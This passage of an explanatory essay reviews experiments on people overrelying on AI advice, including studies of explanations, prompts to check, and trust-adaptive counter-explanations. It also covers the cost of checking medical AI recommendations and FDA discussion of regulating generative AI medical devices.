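Explanations may also make people feel less need to check. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw a chart of how much each feature of the car contributed to the AI's answer. The model was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time. Participants never learned which answers were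 right.

Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how perceived clarity was related to replacing a right answer with the AI's wrong one:

| Link between perceived clarity and adopting wrong answers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct (with trust and responsibility held constant) | −0.255 |
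| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through assigning more responsibility to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The direct link is the benefit designers hope for, since people who understand an answer should be better able to see what is wrong with it. The two indirect links outweighed it. Perceived clarity had almost the same total link (+0.174) with replacing a wrong answer with the AI's right one, so people who found the AI clear took more of both its right and its wrong advice. On average, participants replaced 1.0 right answers with wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers with right ones, so the AI's advice left them slightly worse off.

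These estimates are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers assigned only the charts at random, and the charts raised perceived clarity only modestly. Seeing a chart was barely related to adopting wrong answers (r = 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200). The direct benefit appears only after a statistical adjustment for trust, which is hard to separate from clarity because the two were closely correlated (r = 0.77). People who often followed the AI may also have rated it as competent and responsible afterwards to justify having done so.

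The explanation is still plausible, and it would be a problem for both laws. Matschak and colleagues warn that requiring more explainability may not be enough if it also increases overreliance. They suggest telling users that an explanation may be imprecise, reminding them that the final decision is theirs, and asking them to justify any change of mind. They also recommend recording people's first judgement before they see the AI's explanation. But their participants had given a first answer to every question and still adopted wrong ones.

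### Designs that prompt checking

The idea of requiring a first judgement owes much to Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their experiment with 199 people compared ordinary explanations with three designs meant to make people think: asking for an answer before showing the AI's, making people wait for its advice, and showing the advice only on request. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking. Spillner and colleagues later found that answering first increased overreliance, so it would be premature to write the method into law.

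Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried prompting people only when their trust was unusually high or low. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

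Before testing any remedy, the researchers measured how doctors' reliance on the AI varied with their trust in it. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Only 20 doctors took part in this stage, and some of the difference may be between trusting and sceptical doctors rather than within the same doctor as trust rose and fell.

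The remedy for high trust was a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Showing one when trust was above 8 reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23% across the tasks, without an equal rise in rejection of right advice. Showing counter-explanations all the time was less effective, perhaps because people stopped reading them carefully. On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also helped.

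When trust was below 5, the system instead gave reasons in favour of its answer. This reduced rejection of right advice by 13–31%. By contrast, a ten-second message claiming that the AI was "thinking" did not help. (The message was false, since the AI did no further reasoning.)

This method is hard to use outside an experiment. People had to report their trust after every problem, and the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour. Doctors also rarely get the prompt feedback that kept participants' trust at least partly tied to the AI's record. Giving supporting reasons when trust is low is also risky, because the low trust may be deserved. The simulated AI was right 64–71% of the time, but a developer could use the same technique to win back doctors who had good reason to stop trusting a much worse system.

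### Is checking worth the time?

If a doctor has to check every recommendation, it isn't obvious what the software is for. Warren and colleagues ran into this problem while designing their experiment. In early sessions, people judging whether claims were true, with no time limit, often just read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers had to change the question and add a limit of five minutes per claim before people considered its verdicts. Software that finds the right documents can still save time, but its recommendation adds little for someone who will read them all anyway.

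A simple calculation shows how quickly the cost of checking can grow:

**time per error caught = time per check ÷ (software's error rate × share of errors that checking finds)**

Suppose a check takes four minutes and finds 60% of errors. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, doctors spend about 133 minutes on checking for each error they catch. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, they spend about 667 minutes. That may be reasonable if the error is a missed cancer, but not if it is a badly timed reminder for a routine appointment. Making checks easier would reduce this time. At the 5% error rate, one-minute checks would cut it from 133 minutes to 33.

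People already rely on many things they don't check. A doctor who reads a potassium level on a laboratory report doesn't repeat the test, because others have established that the method works. Fok and Weld allow for this by distinguishing reliance that turned out well from reliance that was sensible given what the person knew. A doctor who follows software with an excellent record on similar patients has relied on it sensibly, even if the software is wrong this time.

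The FDA is considering how to establish such a record for generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency has suggested assessing these devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors. A device would first be tested on its knowledge, safety and communication. Developers would then confirm that it works in realistic conditions, using evidence that could range from an analysis of past patients' data to a randomised trial. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that these ideas are for discussion and not yet policy.

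Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers have lobbied the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, but their argument is sound for errors that a doctor has no realistic way of finding.

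Tested performance also has limits. Software that does well on average can still do poorly for one group of patients, which is why the FDA wants doctors to see how the training data compare with their own patients. Generative AI can change after testing, when a developer updates the model or its instructions. Software can also be accurate overall but wrong in most of the cases where it disagrees with the doctor.

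A hospital could have doctors check only the recommendations that differ from their own judgement. The doctor and the software who assessed 100 patients disagreed about 14 of them, so perfect checking of those 14 recommendations would correct every error except the two that both had made. To identify the disagreements, the doctor would need to judge all 100 patients before seeing the advice. This is a reason to require a first judgement even if it doesn't reduce overreliance.

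If the software is meant to spare doctors that first judgement, a hospital would need another way to choose which recommendations to check. It could check those where a mistake would do the most harm, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample would also show whether the software was as accurate on the hospital's own patients as it had been in testing.
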